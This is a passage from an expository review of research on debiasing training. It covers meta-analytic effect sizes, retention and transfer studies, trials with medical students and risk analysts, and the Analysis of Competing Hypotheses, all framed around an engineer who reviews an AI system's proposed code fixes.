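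In the larger experiment, with 896 people, the recording increased use of the rule by 0.54 standard deviations compared with no lesson. Adding the recording to the written explanation increased use by about the same amount. A second experiment with 494 people gave similar results, but the researchers had chosen the advice so that averaging always led almost exactly to the true weight. Averaging is less reliable with advice from real colleagues, and following the rule more often does not guarantee a similar gain in accuracy.

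*Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) presents an online course of three questions. The first asks how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. The second describes Jack, an introvert who writes computer programs and comes from a group of 5 engineers and 995 lawyers, and asks which he is more likely to be. The third asks whether sharks or horses kill more people. After each question, participants see the answer and an explanation of the bias. They then write four sentences on what they have learned.

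In an experiment with 1,748 British residents, people who took this course did better on four trick questions than people who had no training, with an effect size of 0.52. One question asked what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. Having to justify each answer worked about as well (0.47), and doing both produced no significant further improvement. Asking people to think for at least 20 seconds did not help, although many ignored the request.

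Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, repeated the test with 3,667 people, five reasoning problems and more kinds of instruction. This time, people in the delay groups could not answer early.

| Instruction or training | Average correct out of 5 | Effect size against untrained groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | |
| Rely on reason, not emotion | 2.3 | 0.01 |
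| Wait 20 seconds | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Payment for correct answers | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| Justify each answer | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Training, answers only | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| Training with explanations and writing | 3.2 | 0.58 |

The full course had nearly twice the effect of the short version, so the explanations and the writing seem to matter. People told to rely on reason believed they had reasoned much more than the untrained groups, but they did no better. However, both training groups, unlike the untrained groups, also saw a reminder to pause and reconsider on every test screen, so some of the benefit may have come from that reminder rather than from the course.

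Brief instructions without training can fail. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 people rated the guilt of an innocent suspect. The researchers encouraged some to focus on the evidence rather than the suspect, some to try to prove themselves wrong, and some to do both. None of these instructions made people more accurate. The researchers suspect the instructions were too short to disrupt confirmation bias and may have overloaded people.

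### The average across trials

Swaryandini and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of teaching students to resist cognitive biases. They found 54, with 10,941 participants. Their pooled estimate of g = 0.26 combines 160 results from 41 of these trials.

Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. For example, a trial is at risk if many students drop out of one group, or if its report doesn't explain how the researchers assigned people to groups. Swaryandini and colleagues also found some risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The true average may therefore be lower than 0.26.

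The results differed between biases. According to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an account by members of the research team, overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias hardly changed. Students could understand confirmation bias and still look for information that supported their beliefs. Representativeness was also hard to reduce.

Overconfidence may be easier to reduce because feedback on it is clear. Someone who learns how often her confident answers were right knows what to correct and by how much. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, are well calibrated about rain. Readers get no similar score for how one-sidedly they read. The engineer's company could reasonably expect more from a course on how sure to be of a fix than from one on judging evidence fairly, though the second is closer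 to what it wants.

The same account also reports that educational games outperformed lectures, and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), the psychologist Michael Noetel adds that practice and feedback are more effective than lessons that only explain what bias is. But these comparisons are mostly between different trials. Researchers who build a game may also choose different biases, students and tests from those who give a lecture, so the game may not explain the whole advantage.

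Two trials from 2026 give similarly uneven results. In *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention*, Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar (2026) showed 1,038 teachers and learners short videos of situations that invite one of 21 biases. Half then saw an extra segment with information that changed how the situation looked. The segment reduced biased decisions by 0.51 standard deviations among teachers but only 0.11 among learners, and it helped learners only if the subtitles were in their native language. Teachers were also less biased on unrelated tasks afterwards, which new facts about the first case can't explain. The effect on the original decisions, however, may have come from knowing more about the case rather than from debiasing.

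*Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills* (Mayenson Bremnes, Betrancourt and Sander, 2026) reports a study of 92 fifth-graders. After twelve weeks of lessons on confirmation bias, mistaking correlation for causation and trusting authority, 14 of 16 tests showed significant improvement. That is far more than chance would produce, but it does not measure how much of the children's bias went away.

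### Why single studies report larger effects

The overall effect of 1.68 for the first game is more than six times the pooled figure, but the two numbers measure different things. Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their earlier selves. Going by their reported test statistics, they divided the average improvement by the standard deviation of people's *improvements*. A comparison between groups normally uses the standard deviation of their *scores*. If scores vary equally before and after training, the two are related as follows, where r is the correlation between a person's first and second scores:

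SD of improvements = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

Suppose training lowers bias by 10 points on average, and the standard deviation of scores is 15. Compared with an untrained group that did not change, the effect size is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. Another method divides the average improvement by the standard deviation of the improvements. If the correlation (r) between people's scores before and after training is 0.8, that standard deviation is 9.5, and the same 10 points give an effect size of 1.05. The two methods give the same result when r is 0.5.

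The choice of comparison group also matters, though less. Isler and colleagues found an effect of 0.52 compared with people who went straight to the test, and 0.45 compared with people who first wrote a few sentences about an object. In Boston, the untrained group only took a short break, while the trained participants spent up to an hour learning which answers the researchers considered biased.

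Tests that resemble the training also produce larger effects. The games taught rules for several of the problems that appeared in the tests, with different content. Anyone who remembers the rule can answer many questions about representativeness correctly, which may be why Morewedge and colleagues had their greatest success with a bias that seemed hard to reduce in the pooled trials. Isler and Yilmaz likewise warn that their course may have worked because both the course and the test used reasoning problems. However, players of the first game also improved on kinds of confirmation bias that it had not taught.

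The scoring could also make the training look more effective than it was. In one of Yoon and colleagues' questions on projection, people said whether they approved of lifetime appointments for Supreme Court judges and guessed how many Americans agreed with them. In polls, 60% disapproved. Someone who disapproved and guessed 92% scored 0.20, where 1 means no bias. Someone who disapproved and guessed 5% would have scored 1, because only overestimates counted as bias. In the numerical anchoring questions, people whose answers were too far from the anchor also got full marks. Someone who had learned only to move a long way from the anchor, or to assume that most people disagree with her, would have appeared unbiased while making large errors.

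Some of the gap is probably real, because the pooled figure includes lectures and other weak courses, and an hour of explanation, feedback and practice should do better than the average lesson. In Boston, the trained group's advantage over an untrained group was at least 1.27 standard deviations. Changing the calculation alone, including the adjustment to earlier scores, is unlikely to bring that close to 0.26.

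Finally, a small study with a disappointing result may never be published. With 30 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.52 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.26 and journals published only significant positive results, every published study of that size would report at least twice the true effect. This objection is weaker for the games, because Morewedge and colleagues told their sponsor the sample sizes in advance and independent analysts confirmed the results.

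Researchers do publish some failures. *Debiasing the Influence of Demographic and Appearance Cues in Social Engineering* (2025) describes an interactive exercise in which people played roles and reflected on their own biases. The exercise was more elaborate than most of the courses above, but it did not significantly reduce bias. The participants' comments were still encouraging, and an employer who judged the exercise by them would probably have bought it. Based on those comments, the researchers suggested that such methods could still be useful in organisations.

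## Whether trained habits transfer to new problems and last

The engineer takes her company's course on confirmation bias and does well on the final test. Three weeks later, on a busy afternoon, the AI system proposes a fix with a convincing explanation, and nothing on her screen mentions bias. The course has worked only if she handles this fix differently than she would have before. That requires retention, meaning the effect of training persists after a delay, and transfer, meaning it extends to problems or settings unlike those in the training. Researchers have tested retention much more often than transfer, and have hardly ever tested transfer to a decision that people didn't know was a test.

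### Noticing, recalling and applying

*Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021) reports two Dutch experiments and follows the psychologists Barnett and Ceci in dividing transfer into three steps. The engineer has to notice that this fix calls for something she learned on the course. She has to recall the rule to start with the test most likely to fail. Then she has to apply it by working out which test that is. If she fails at any step, she will probably approve the fix, as she would have without the course.

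It is hard to notice that a rule applies to a new problem because people learn rules through examples and tend to remember the details of the examples. Someone whose course used only cases about login pages may not think of the rule when she meets a fault in refunds. Aczel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fong and Nisbett taught people about the reliability of large samples, using examples from one of two subjects. Right after the lesson, people did equally well in both subjects. Two weeks later, they did better in the one they had studied. If that is typical, the ability to apply a lesson to a new subject fades sooner than the ability to apply it in the subject where it was taught.

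Tests of training also differ in how far they move from what people practised.

| Distance from the training | Example for the engineer |
|---|---|
| New item of the same kind | The course test shows her another written explanation of a payment fix |
| New format | A colleague describes a fix aloud in a meeting |
| New subject | A test asks her to choose between two job candidates |
| Real decision | She has to approve a fix at work, and nobody mentions the course |

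Researchers call it near transfer when the test closely resembles the training and far transfer when it differs more, but they draw the line in different places, so it is safer to look at what people had to do in each study.

In the larger Dutch experiment, 188 psychology students watched a 15-minute video about judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even when the conclusion is hard to believe. They then practised with feedback. The table gives their average scores as a share of the maximum:

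| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem, new story | 42% | 65% |
| Same logic inside a short news item | 25% | 61% |
| Different puzzle that needs the same logic | 17% | 35% |

One of the different puzzles gave students four medical files and a rule that every unnatural death leads to an autopsy. They had to say which files would show whether hospitals followed the rule. The correct files are those marked "unnatural death" and "no autopsy". Students improved on these puzzles too, but still got most of them wrong when tested minutes after the lesson. The study had no untrained group, so practice at the test may explain some of the improvement.

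### What researchers had tested by 2021

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, screened 52 studies and found only 12 that met their standards. They counted a study as testing retention only if it measured bias at least 14 days after training, and as testing transfer only if it observed what people did in a different, realistic setting without telling them it was a test. All 12 studies tested retention, and one also tested transfer.

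The evidence on retention was fairly encouraging but narrow. Eleven of the 12 studies, including those by Morewedge and colleagues, used games or videos, and most dealt with the same six biases, which matter to intelligence analysts. Improvements often lasted 8 to 12 weeks, and no study tested people later than that. In one study, people who had watched a video or played a game showed less projection straight afterwards, but after 12 weeks only the players still did. In another, the benefit of a slideshow had shrunk after four weeks unless students had also played a game. A second session reduced bias further in three of the four studies that tried one.

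However, improvement from repeated testing can be mistaken for retention of the training. In one experiment, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it. The games reduced bias by more than the video did.

Korteling and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to expect bias training to improve real-life decisions much, and asked for studies lasting at least a year. Four years later, Swaryandini and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials and still considered it an open question whether the training transfers beyond the classroom.

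### A business case that was secretly a test

The one transfer study that met the standard took place at HEC Paris, a French business school. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, offered graduate students a session with the detective game about a missing neighbour. The game teaches people to look for evidence against a theory as well as for it. One exercise describes a cake that turned out well with honey, margarine and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the player should bake the cake again without honey and change nothing else.

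The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Each ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or to withdraw and accept a certain loss. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, with no apparent pattern. Students could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold only by comparing this graph with a second one, which showed races without a failure. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody had announced the case or linked it to the game, and different teachers ran the case and the game.

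Some students happened to play the training game before the case and others after it. Of the 108 who had not yet played, 72.2% made the wrong decision, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played. The difference was 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 25 points.

The journal's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* says that trained students were 19% less likely to race. A printed version of the article mistakenly says 29%. Among untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, and the share was 13.4 percentage points lower among trained students, which is a 19% reduction. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer, and called it low. On balance, training changed the decisions of about 13 students in every 100, but 28 in every 100 would have withdrawn without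 it, so their decisions could not show what they had learned.

The students chose their own training dates, so more careful students may have signed up for earlier sessions. Those who signed up but never came also counted as untrained. The difference remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades, work experience and a short test of reflective thinking. It also held among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case: 73% of the untrained and 48% of the trained chose to race. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, though random assignment would have been better.

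A harder explanation to rule out is that the game simply made people cautious, because withdrawing from the race was both the right choice and the safe one. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident in their decisions and that this did not explain their choices, but confidence in a decision is not the same as willingness to take risks. Trained students also gave temperature no more attention in their written reasons than untrained students did, although temperature is the reason withdrawing is right. A second case, in which the data favoured racing, would have distinguished better judgment from caution.

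The students' written reasons hint at how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. The training therefore seems to have reduced the number of supporting arguments rather than prompting objections, as considering the opposite is meant to do. But the students may have written their reasons to justify a choice they had already made.

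Korteling and colleagues object that the game may have taught only a narrow technique, looking for contrary evidence when testing a theory, without reducing the wider tendency to favour one's own beliefs. They may be right, but a technique that staff use unprompted on an unfamiliar problem is still useful to an employer. The objection matters more for judgments where the technique doesn't help. For example, an engineer who has learned to run the test most likely to fail could still interpret the results too favourably.

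The evidence that the effect lasted is weak. Of the 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks before the case, 63.2% chose to race. That is not significantly worse than the 56.8% among those who had trained within the previous 11 days, but its difference from the untrained students' 72.2% could also be due to chance.

### Ten biases and one afternoon

Aczel and colleagues designed their training to help people notice when a rule applies. They randomly assigned 154 Hungarian students to two training groups and an untrained one. For some biases, the trained students worked in twos and threes to find what several stories had in common, then recalled making the same mistake and planned how to avoid it. For the other biases, they heard a lecture with the same examples and advice. The two training groups learned each bias by different methods. A session took about three hours and covered ten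 biases.

Elsewhere, management students who learned a bargaining principle by comparing stories were nearly three times as likely to use it in a negotiation as those who only read the stories.

Four weeks later, Aczel and colleagues tested nine of the ten biases, leaving out the planning fallacy because they could not measure it in the same way. They found no significant improvement in anchoring, framing, overconfidence, sunk costs (letting money already spent influence a decision) or outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). The only improvement was in a combined score for four statistical biases, such as trusting small samples too much. Students who had compared stories about these biases did better than untrained students, but not significantly better than those who had heard the lecture.

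Even that result could be luck, because if training had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 11% of the time. But the researchers measured each bias with a single question and had only about 50 students in each group, so they could easily have missed moderate improvements.

The students' own reports suggested a better result. Nearly half of those who had trained said they had since made everyday decisions differently. For the statistical biases, 58% of those who had compared stories said so, against 32% of those who had heard the lecture. These reports may be sincere, but people who have just spent an afternoon on bias may also be more inclined to remember their decisions as improved.

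Aczel and colleagues suggest that training reduced the statistical biases because many students hadn't known the rules, which can be taught in an afternoon. Someone who knows that past spending shouldn't matter but still can't bring herself to abandon a project needs a different kind of help.

### From television comedies to basketball

People may also carry over a way of thinking without learning any rule. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, asked students who followed basketball to explain how the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division. As in the earlier baseball experiment by Hirt and Markman, explaining a win made it seem more likely. Some students then did an unrelated task using a list of 15 television comedies. They were told that *M\*A\*S\*H* was the favourite for best ever, and named either two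 or eight others with a real chance. Other students did the same task with American football teams. All the students then estimated Portland's chances.

Students who had named two alternatives gave Portland a lower chance than those who had named eight, and it made no difference whether they had been thinking about football or television. They also ranked the Sacramento Kings, who were then leading the division, higher. Both effects appeared only among students with a low "need for structure", who are comfortable with ambiguity. The exercise had no significant effect on the basketball estimates of students who prefer order and predictability.

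The reported analysis compares naming two alternatives with naming eight. It does not compare either group with students who had only explained a Portland win, so naming two may have reduced the bias or naming eight may have increased it. The study took place in one session, with fewer than 30 people in each group. For the engineer, the equivalent would be a warm-up puzzle at the start of her shift. Hirt and colleagues give some reason to think it could affect her next decision, but no evidence that it would still help hours later.

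### A semester of practice

The strongest evidence that the effects of training can last comes from the critical thinking class that Bishop et al. studied. The class taught five rules: correlation alone doesn't establish a cause; extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean); unrecoverable costs shouldn't count in a decision; an option is only good if it beats the alternatives; and in independent events, such as coin tosses, a run of one outcome doesn't make the other more likely.

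Students commit to each rule in an easy case, such as the three envelopes, before they meet harder ones. The easy case for the rule about causes is someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Students reject this reasoning in front of the class and learn the slogan "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." Weeks later, they judge whether the death penalty deters murder or whether an exercise programme works. Some may answer the first question from their politics and the second from their own experience, and then have to admit that they broke a rule they had publicly accepted.

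The class mixes problems on different rules, so students have to work out which rule applies each time, as they would outside the classroom. If a week's homework were all about sunk costs, they would know which rule to use before reading the first problem. The Dutch researchers report that earlier, much shorter lessons with mixed practice did not produce transfer to new types of problem, so mixed practice may need a whole semester to work. Bishop et al. acknowledge that they can't say which part of the course was responsible. The slogans or the wish for a good grade may also have helped.

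The study compared 113 students in this class with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The students rated how much reason a set of facts gave to accept a conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). One question asked whether a non-refundable $500 deposit on a beach house gives a man reason to go there when he now realises he would much prefer the mountains. At the start of the semester, both groups rated this reason at about 5.5. At the end, the other classes' rating had not changed, while the trained students' rating had dropped to 1.4, close to the correct answer of 1. The effect size was 2.01 for this rule and between 0.91 and 1.42 for three of the others. On the coin-toss question, both groups did well from the start, which left little room for improvement.

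Those questions were the same at the start and the end. Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new ones. One, which replaced the question about the beach house, was whether a country should continue a war because of the lives it had already lost. The table gives these 94 students' average ratings, where lower is better. The effect sizes compare the two groups at 16 months, using the reported averages and standard deviations.

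| Rule | End of course, trained / untrained | 16 months later, trained / untrained | Effect size at 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 2.32 / 4.26 | 3.39 / 4.98 | 0.97 |
| Regression to the mean | 2.04 / 4.86 | 3.18 / 4.25 | 0.64 |
| Sunk costs | 1.54 / 5.38 | 1.86 / 4.17 | 1.32 |
| Alternatives | 2.39 / 5.45 | 2.32 / 4.95 | 1.52 |
| Coin tosses | 1.93 / 2.35 | 1.86 / 2.52 | 0.36 |

The differences were still large after 16 months. Bishop et al. report effects above 0.80 for the first four rules, but those figures describe results across all three tests. At 16 months alone, the advantage on regression to the mean was smaller. It had also shrunk by more than half since the end of the course, though the new question may have been a worse test of the rule.

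Both groups gave similar answers at the start and only one improved, so the students' choice of class is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But people who sign up for critical thinking may be keener to learn it, so a company that sends all its reviewers on such a course may not get the same results.

Dropout is a bigger worry at 16 months, when only 28 of the 113 trained students replied. About the same share of the other group replied (66 of 284). The 28 had scored much like the rest of their class at the end of the course, but they may still have been the ones who remembered the course best.

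A course like this could also teach people to distrust every argument, so Bishop et al. included two sound ones. In one of the faulty arguments, a country passes a law against crime, and crime falls by 3%. The sound version adds that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. At the end of the course, trained students found the argument more convincing with this comparison, rating the faulty version at 2.73 and the sound one at 3.97. Untrained students rated them at 4.65 and 4.24, so they found the argument slightly less convincing with the comparison.

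The trained students had also become a little more sceptical. After 16 months, they rated the two sound arguments 0.5 and 0.7 points lower than untrained students did. If scepticism lowered their ratings of the corresponding faulty arguments by the same amount, it would explain roughly 30% of their advantage on those two rules.

The main limitation is that the final test hardly required former students to notice for themselves that critical thinking was relevant. Its questions were new, but they had the same format as before and came from the researchers, one of whom had taught the class. Bishop et al. therefore provide good evidence that people can recall and apply a rule after 16 months, but little evidence that they notice when to use it. Sellier and colleagues did test whether people notice, but with a single decision.

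### What a prompt can replace

If a prompt appears at the moment of judgment, the engineer can skip the first two steps, noticing and recalling. According to Sellier and colleagues, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted training because people may learn to correct a bias when something reminds them of it, but real decisions come without reminders. A company that controls its own approval form can use the form to supply a reminder every time.

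The Dutch experiments tested how much such reminders help. After the lesson, one group of students got no help with the harder problems. The other three groups got a hint that the rules from the lesson applied. One of these was also told to write the rules down from memory, and another was given a printed list of them. None of the four groups did significantly better than the others in either experiment. Even with the rules in front of them, students often couldn't work out how to apply them to an unfamiliar problem.

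Prompts may still be useful. The students had finished the lesson minutes earlier, so most of them probably realised without a hint that it was relevant. A reviewer who took a course last year has more to gain from a hint. The experiments were also too small to detect a modest benefit, and in the larger one, students who could write down more of the rules solved more of the problems. But the results count against relying on a prompt alone, since the engineer can read "run the test most likely to fail" on every form and still pick the wrong test.

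A prompt also works only where someone has thought to put one. The two-reasons rule covers approvals, but the engineer makes other judgments without a form, such as which of the AI's reports to read closely. And when she does fill in the form, she answers the same question every time, even if the danger is different. Suppose the company has spent three months adapting its software to a design that the AI proposed, and the design now looks poor. Listing two reasons why the latest fix might be wrong won't make her ask whether those three months are influencing her. Someone still has to notice which rule the situation calls for, and with a fixed form, the designer has to choose the rule before seeing the case.

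Training and prompting can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The company could have reviewers practise with the actual approval form on old fixes whose results it already knows, including some cases where the form's question is the wrong one. The practice would teach them how to apply the rule, and the form would remind them of it at work. None of these experiments tested that combination or followed people who answered the same prompt every day for months.

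## Results with doctors, intelligence analysts and other professionals

An overseer's work is more like a doctor's or an intelligence analyst's than a student's in an experiment. Doctors and analysts judge many cases, know their subject, are often short of time and may have to follow a written procedure. Some results with experienced people were encouraging. Considering the opposite reduced anchoring among German car experts and British public managers, and an hour of training made volunteer forecasters more accurate. Results in medicine and intelligence, where researchers have tested longer procedures, are more mixed. In several experiments, people thought of more possibilities or checked more evidence but were no more likely to reach the right answer.

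### Training national risk analysts

Many governments publish an assessment of the main threats to their country, such as floods and wars, every five years. In 2022, one European country held a conference for the analysts who had worked on its latest assessment. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested debiasing training at the conference on 71 of the analysts, more than half of all such analysts in the country. They gave the same training to 118 master's students. Of these participants, 56 analysts and 116 students completed the tests before and after the training.

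The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on bias and then worked together on the motor-racing case that had served as the hidden test at HEC Paris. In the tests, they answered questions about how they would check a theory, some on national risks and others on unrelated subjects. The score was the share of answers that showed confirmation bias.

Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in the analysts and the students, but most of it remained. After training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than 35% of the questions on average, and the students to more than 45%. Going by the reported test statistics, the before-and-after effect size was a little under 0.4, about the same as for the training video that Morewedge and colleagues tested and much smaller than for their game.

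The experiment had no untrained group, so some of this improvement may have come from practice, as in the Boston experiment by Yoon and colleagues. An easier second test can't explain the result, because Heerma van Voss and colleagues used different questions in the second test and varied which set came first. They tested people straight after the training and did not examine whether the analysts' risk forecasts became more accurate.

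The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even, to the researchers' surprise, on questions outside their field. They were no less biased about national risks than about other subjects. The engineer's knowledge of payment software may therefore give her no extra protection from bias when she judges a payment fix.

Both groups also had a bias blind spot, which shrank only slightly after training. The size of the blind spot was unrelated to how biased people were, with correlations below 0.1. People whose blind spot shrank more did not reduce their confirmation bias more. An employer therefore can't find the reviewers who most need help by asking them how biased they are.

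### Asking what else it could be

A doctor who spots a broken bone on an X-ray may stop looking and miss a dislocated finger on the same image. Medical teachers have proposed "cognitive forcing strategies" to prevent such errors, which are rules that make a doctor pause at a certain point and ask what else the diagnosis could be, or whether there is a second problem.

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) taught cognitive forcing strategies to 145 final-year medical students in a 90-minute seminar with practice cases. Another 46 students had no seminar. More than three weeks later, both groups worked through six test cases in an exam.

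| Type of case (two of each) | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Two problems: looked for the second | 52% | 48% |
| Rare disease that resembles a common one: found the rare one | 45% | 45% |
| Only one problem: reported a second that wasn't there | 64% | 77% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the students reported a second problem when there was none, so they weren't simply giving up too soon. They seem to have had trouble telling real problems from imaginary ones, and a reminder to keep looking doesn't teach students how to do that.

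This trial could have missed a benefit smaller than about 20 percentage points, and the researchers allocated students by teaching group rather than at random. The delay may also have mattered, but it probably doesn't fully explain the result. In a pilot by Sherbino, Yip and colleagues, 47 of the 56 students took the test immediately, and the researchers still concluded that students applied the strategies poorly.

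In guided reflection, a more detailed method, doctors re-examine the evidence. They write down their first diagnosis and list the findings for and against it. They then name some alternatives, do the same for each, rank all the diagnoses and choose one. In a 2016 review of ways to improve diagnostic reasoning, Lambe and colleagues found that guided reflection had the most consistent success, with benefits in five studies.

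Lambe, Hevey and Kelly's own trial, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), had a different result. They randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four written cases from first impressions or by guided reflection with either two or six alternatives, and found that guided reflection had no effect on accuracy.

| | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
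|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Reflection brought the right diagnosis to mind more often, as one would expect when people are allowed to name several. But the students seldom switched to it. They corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and changed 40 right ones to wrong ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is not evidence of a benefit.

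Students asked for six alternatives were no more confident in their first answer than students asked for two, although the hindsight experiments by Sanna and colleagues suggested they might be. But those asked for six came up with only about three on average, so few of them made the long search that seems to make the method backfire.

Both research teams suggest that students already reason slowly and carefully, which would leave reflection little to add. Experienced doctors rely more on quick recognition and might benefit more, but one trial counts against this. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a mnemonic called SLOW, which prompts users to slow down and think about the case. The participants were medical professionals in Britain, Ireland and North America, and the cases were designed to induce bias. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*,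 the mnemonic made no difference to their accuracy.

Other trials have found benefits. One, described in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, gave mental health professionals written cases about bipolar disorder in children that were meant to provoke particular errors. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* also cites a benefit for final-year medical students on five cases, but the students were not randomly assigned.

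The most relevant result for overseers comes from a study of 79 trainee doctors in *From Classroom to Clinic*. Each case came with a diagnosis suggested by the referring doctor, much as an engineer reviewing an AI's fix also sees the AI's explanation. Trainees confirmed 17.6% of misleading suggestions when they reflected, compared with 25.9% when they didn't. When the suggestion was correct, they were right 62.0% of the time with reflection and 49.1% without it. This suggests that reflection did more than make them suspicious, since suspicion alone should have led them to reject more of the correct suggestions too. But the study used written cases, and about two thirds of the errors that followed misleading suggestions remained.

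Results may differ in real practice. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that most studies of how doctors think have used experiments or simulations. There is even less evidence in nursing, where only five of 77 studies of bias tested a remedy, according to *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026).

### Bias or missing knowledge

Reflection can't supply missing knowledge, and the results of Lambe and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this matters. In about 30% of cases, students who reflected didn't list the correct diagnosis. In roughly another 30%, they listed it but chose a different one.

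Missing knowledge probably explains many of the cases where the right diagnosis never came up. It may also explain some of the others, because a student can know the name of a disease without knowing which findings distinguish it from the alternatives. Another student may know those findings but favour her first idea and read the case to fit it. Only the second student could correct her answer by rereading the same case more fairly.

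Researchers disagree about whether medical errors come more often from faulty thinking or from a lack of knowledge. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) attributes them largely to faulty thinking, and describes the evidence on bias training as mixed but tending to show a benefit. *10 tips for clinical educators* (2026) takes a similar view of the causes. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016), however, concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them to reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, concludes that bias and missing knowledge contribute about equally.

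The dispute is hard to settle by examining old mistakes. A reviewer who knows that a patient had a blood clot can easily say that the doctor "stopped looking too soon", but this may be hindsight bias. The causes can also combine, since a doctor who knows a disease only vaguely is less likely to think of it before settling on another diagnosis.

Experiments that create a bias can better separate its possible causes. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 cases, some with a striking but misleading finding at the beginning or end. Students should have spent less time on those cases if the finding made them stop too soon, and more if it made two diagnoses compete. The researchers concluded that students stopped too soon. Asking "What else could it be?" is meant to prevent this kind of error, but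 the experiment did not test whether it does.

The company may only need to prompt the engineer if she knows that refunds use a separate database but forgot to consider it. If nobody has told her about the database, she needs a diagram of the system or a colleague who knows it.

### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have made one form of reflection into an official procedure. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, usually called ACH, to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

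1. List all the possible explanations (hypotheses), so that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including anything one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
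5. Count the evidence *against* each hypothesis. The one with the least against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important pieces of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and why the others were rejected.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or cast doubt on it.

Suppose the engineer learns that some customers have paid twice. She suspects the AI's latest fix, but the cause could also be a fault at a bank or customers clicking the button twice.

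| Evidence | The AI's fix | The bank | Double clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It began the day the fix went live | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| It affects customers of only one bank | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The payments are a hundredth of a second apart | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Customers are complaining | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
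| **Evidence against** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

The complaints fit every explanation, so she removes them in step 4. She also notices from the table that her own theory doesn't explain why only one bank is affected. An analyst looking only for supporting evidence might have stopped at the first row.

The count leaves two explanations tied. She could mark especially strong conflicts as "highly inconsistent" and give them two points, but the method has no rule for deciding which conflicts deserve it. It also leaves out base rates. If nine in ten earlier cases of double payment came from faulty fixes, she should suspect the fix more, but the count would stay the same.

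### Testing ACH on working analysts

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested this method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day of ACH training and then use the method on a problem. The others could solve the same problem however they liked.

The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. They also knew which of these features the man had. The correct method combines the two kinds of information:

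probability of a tribe ∝ its share of the population × probability of the man's features in that tribe

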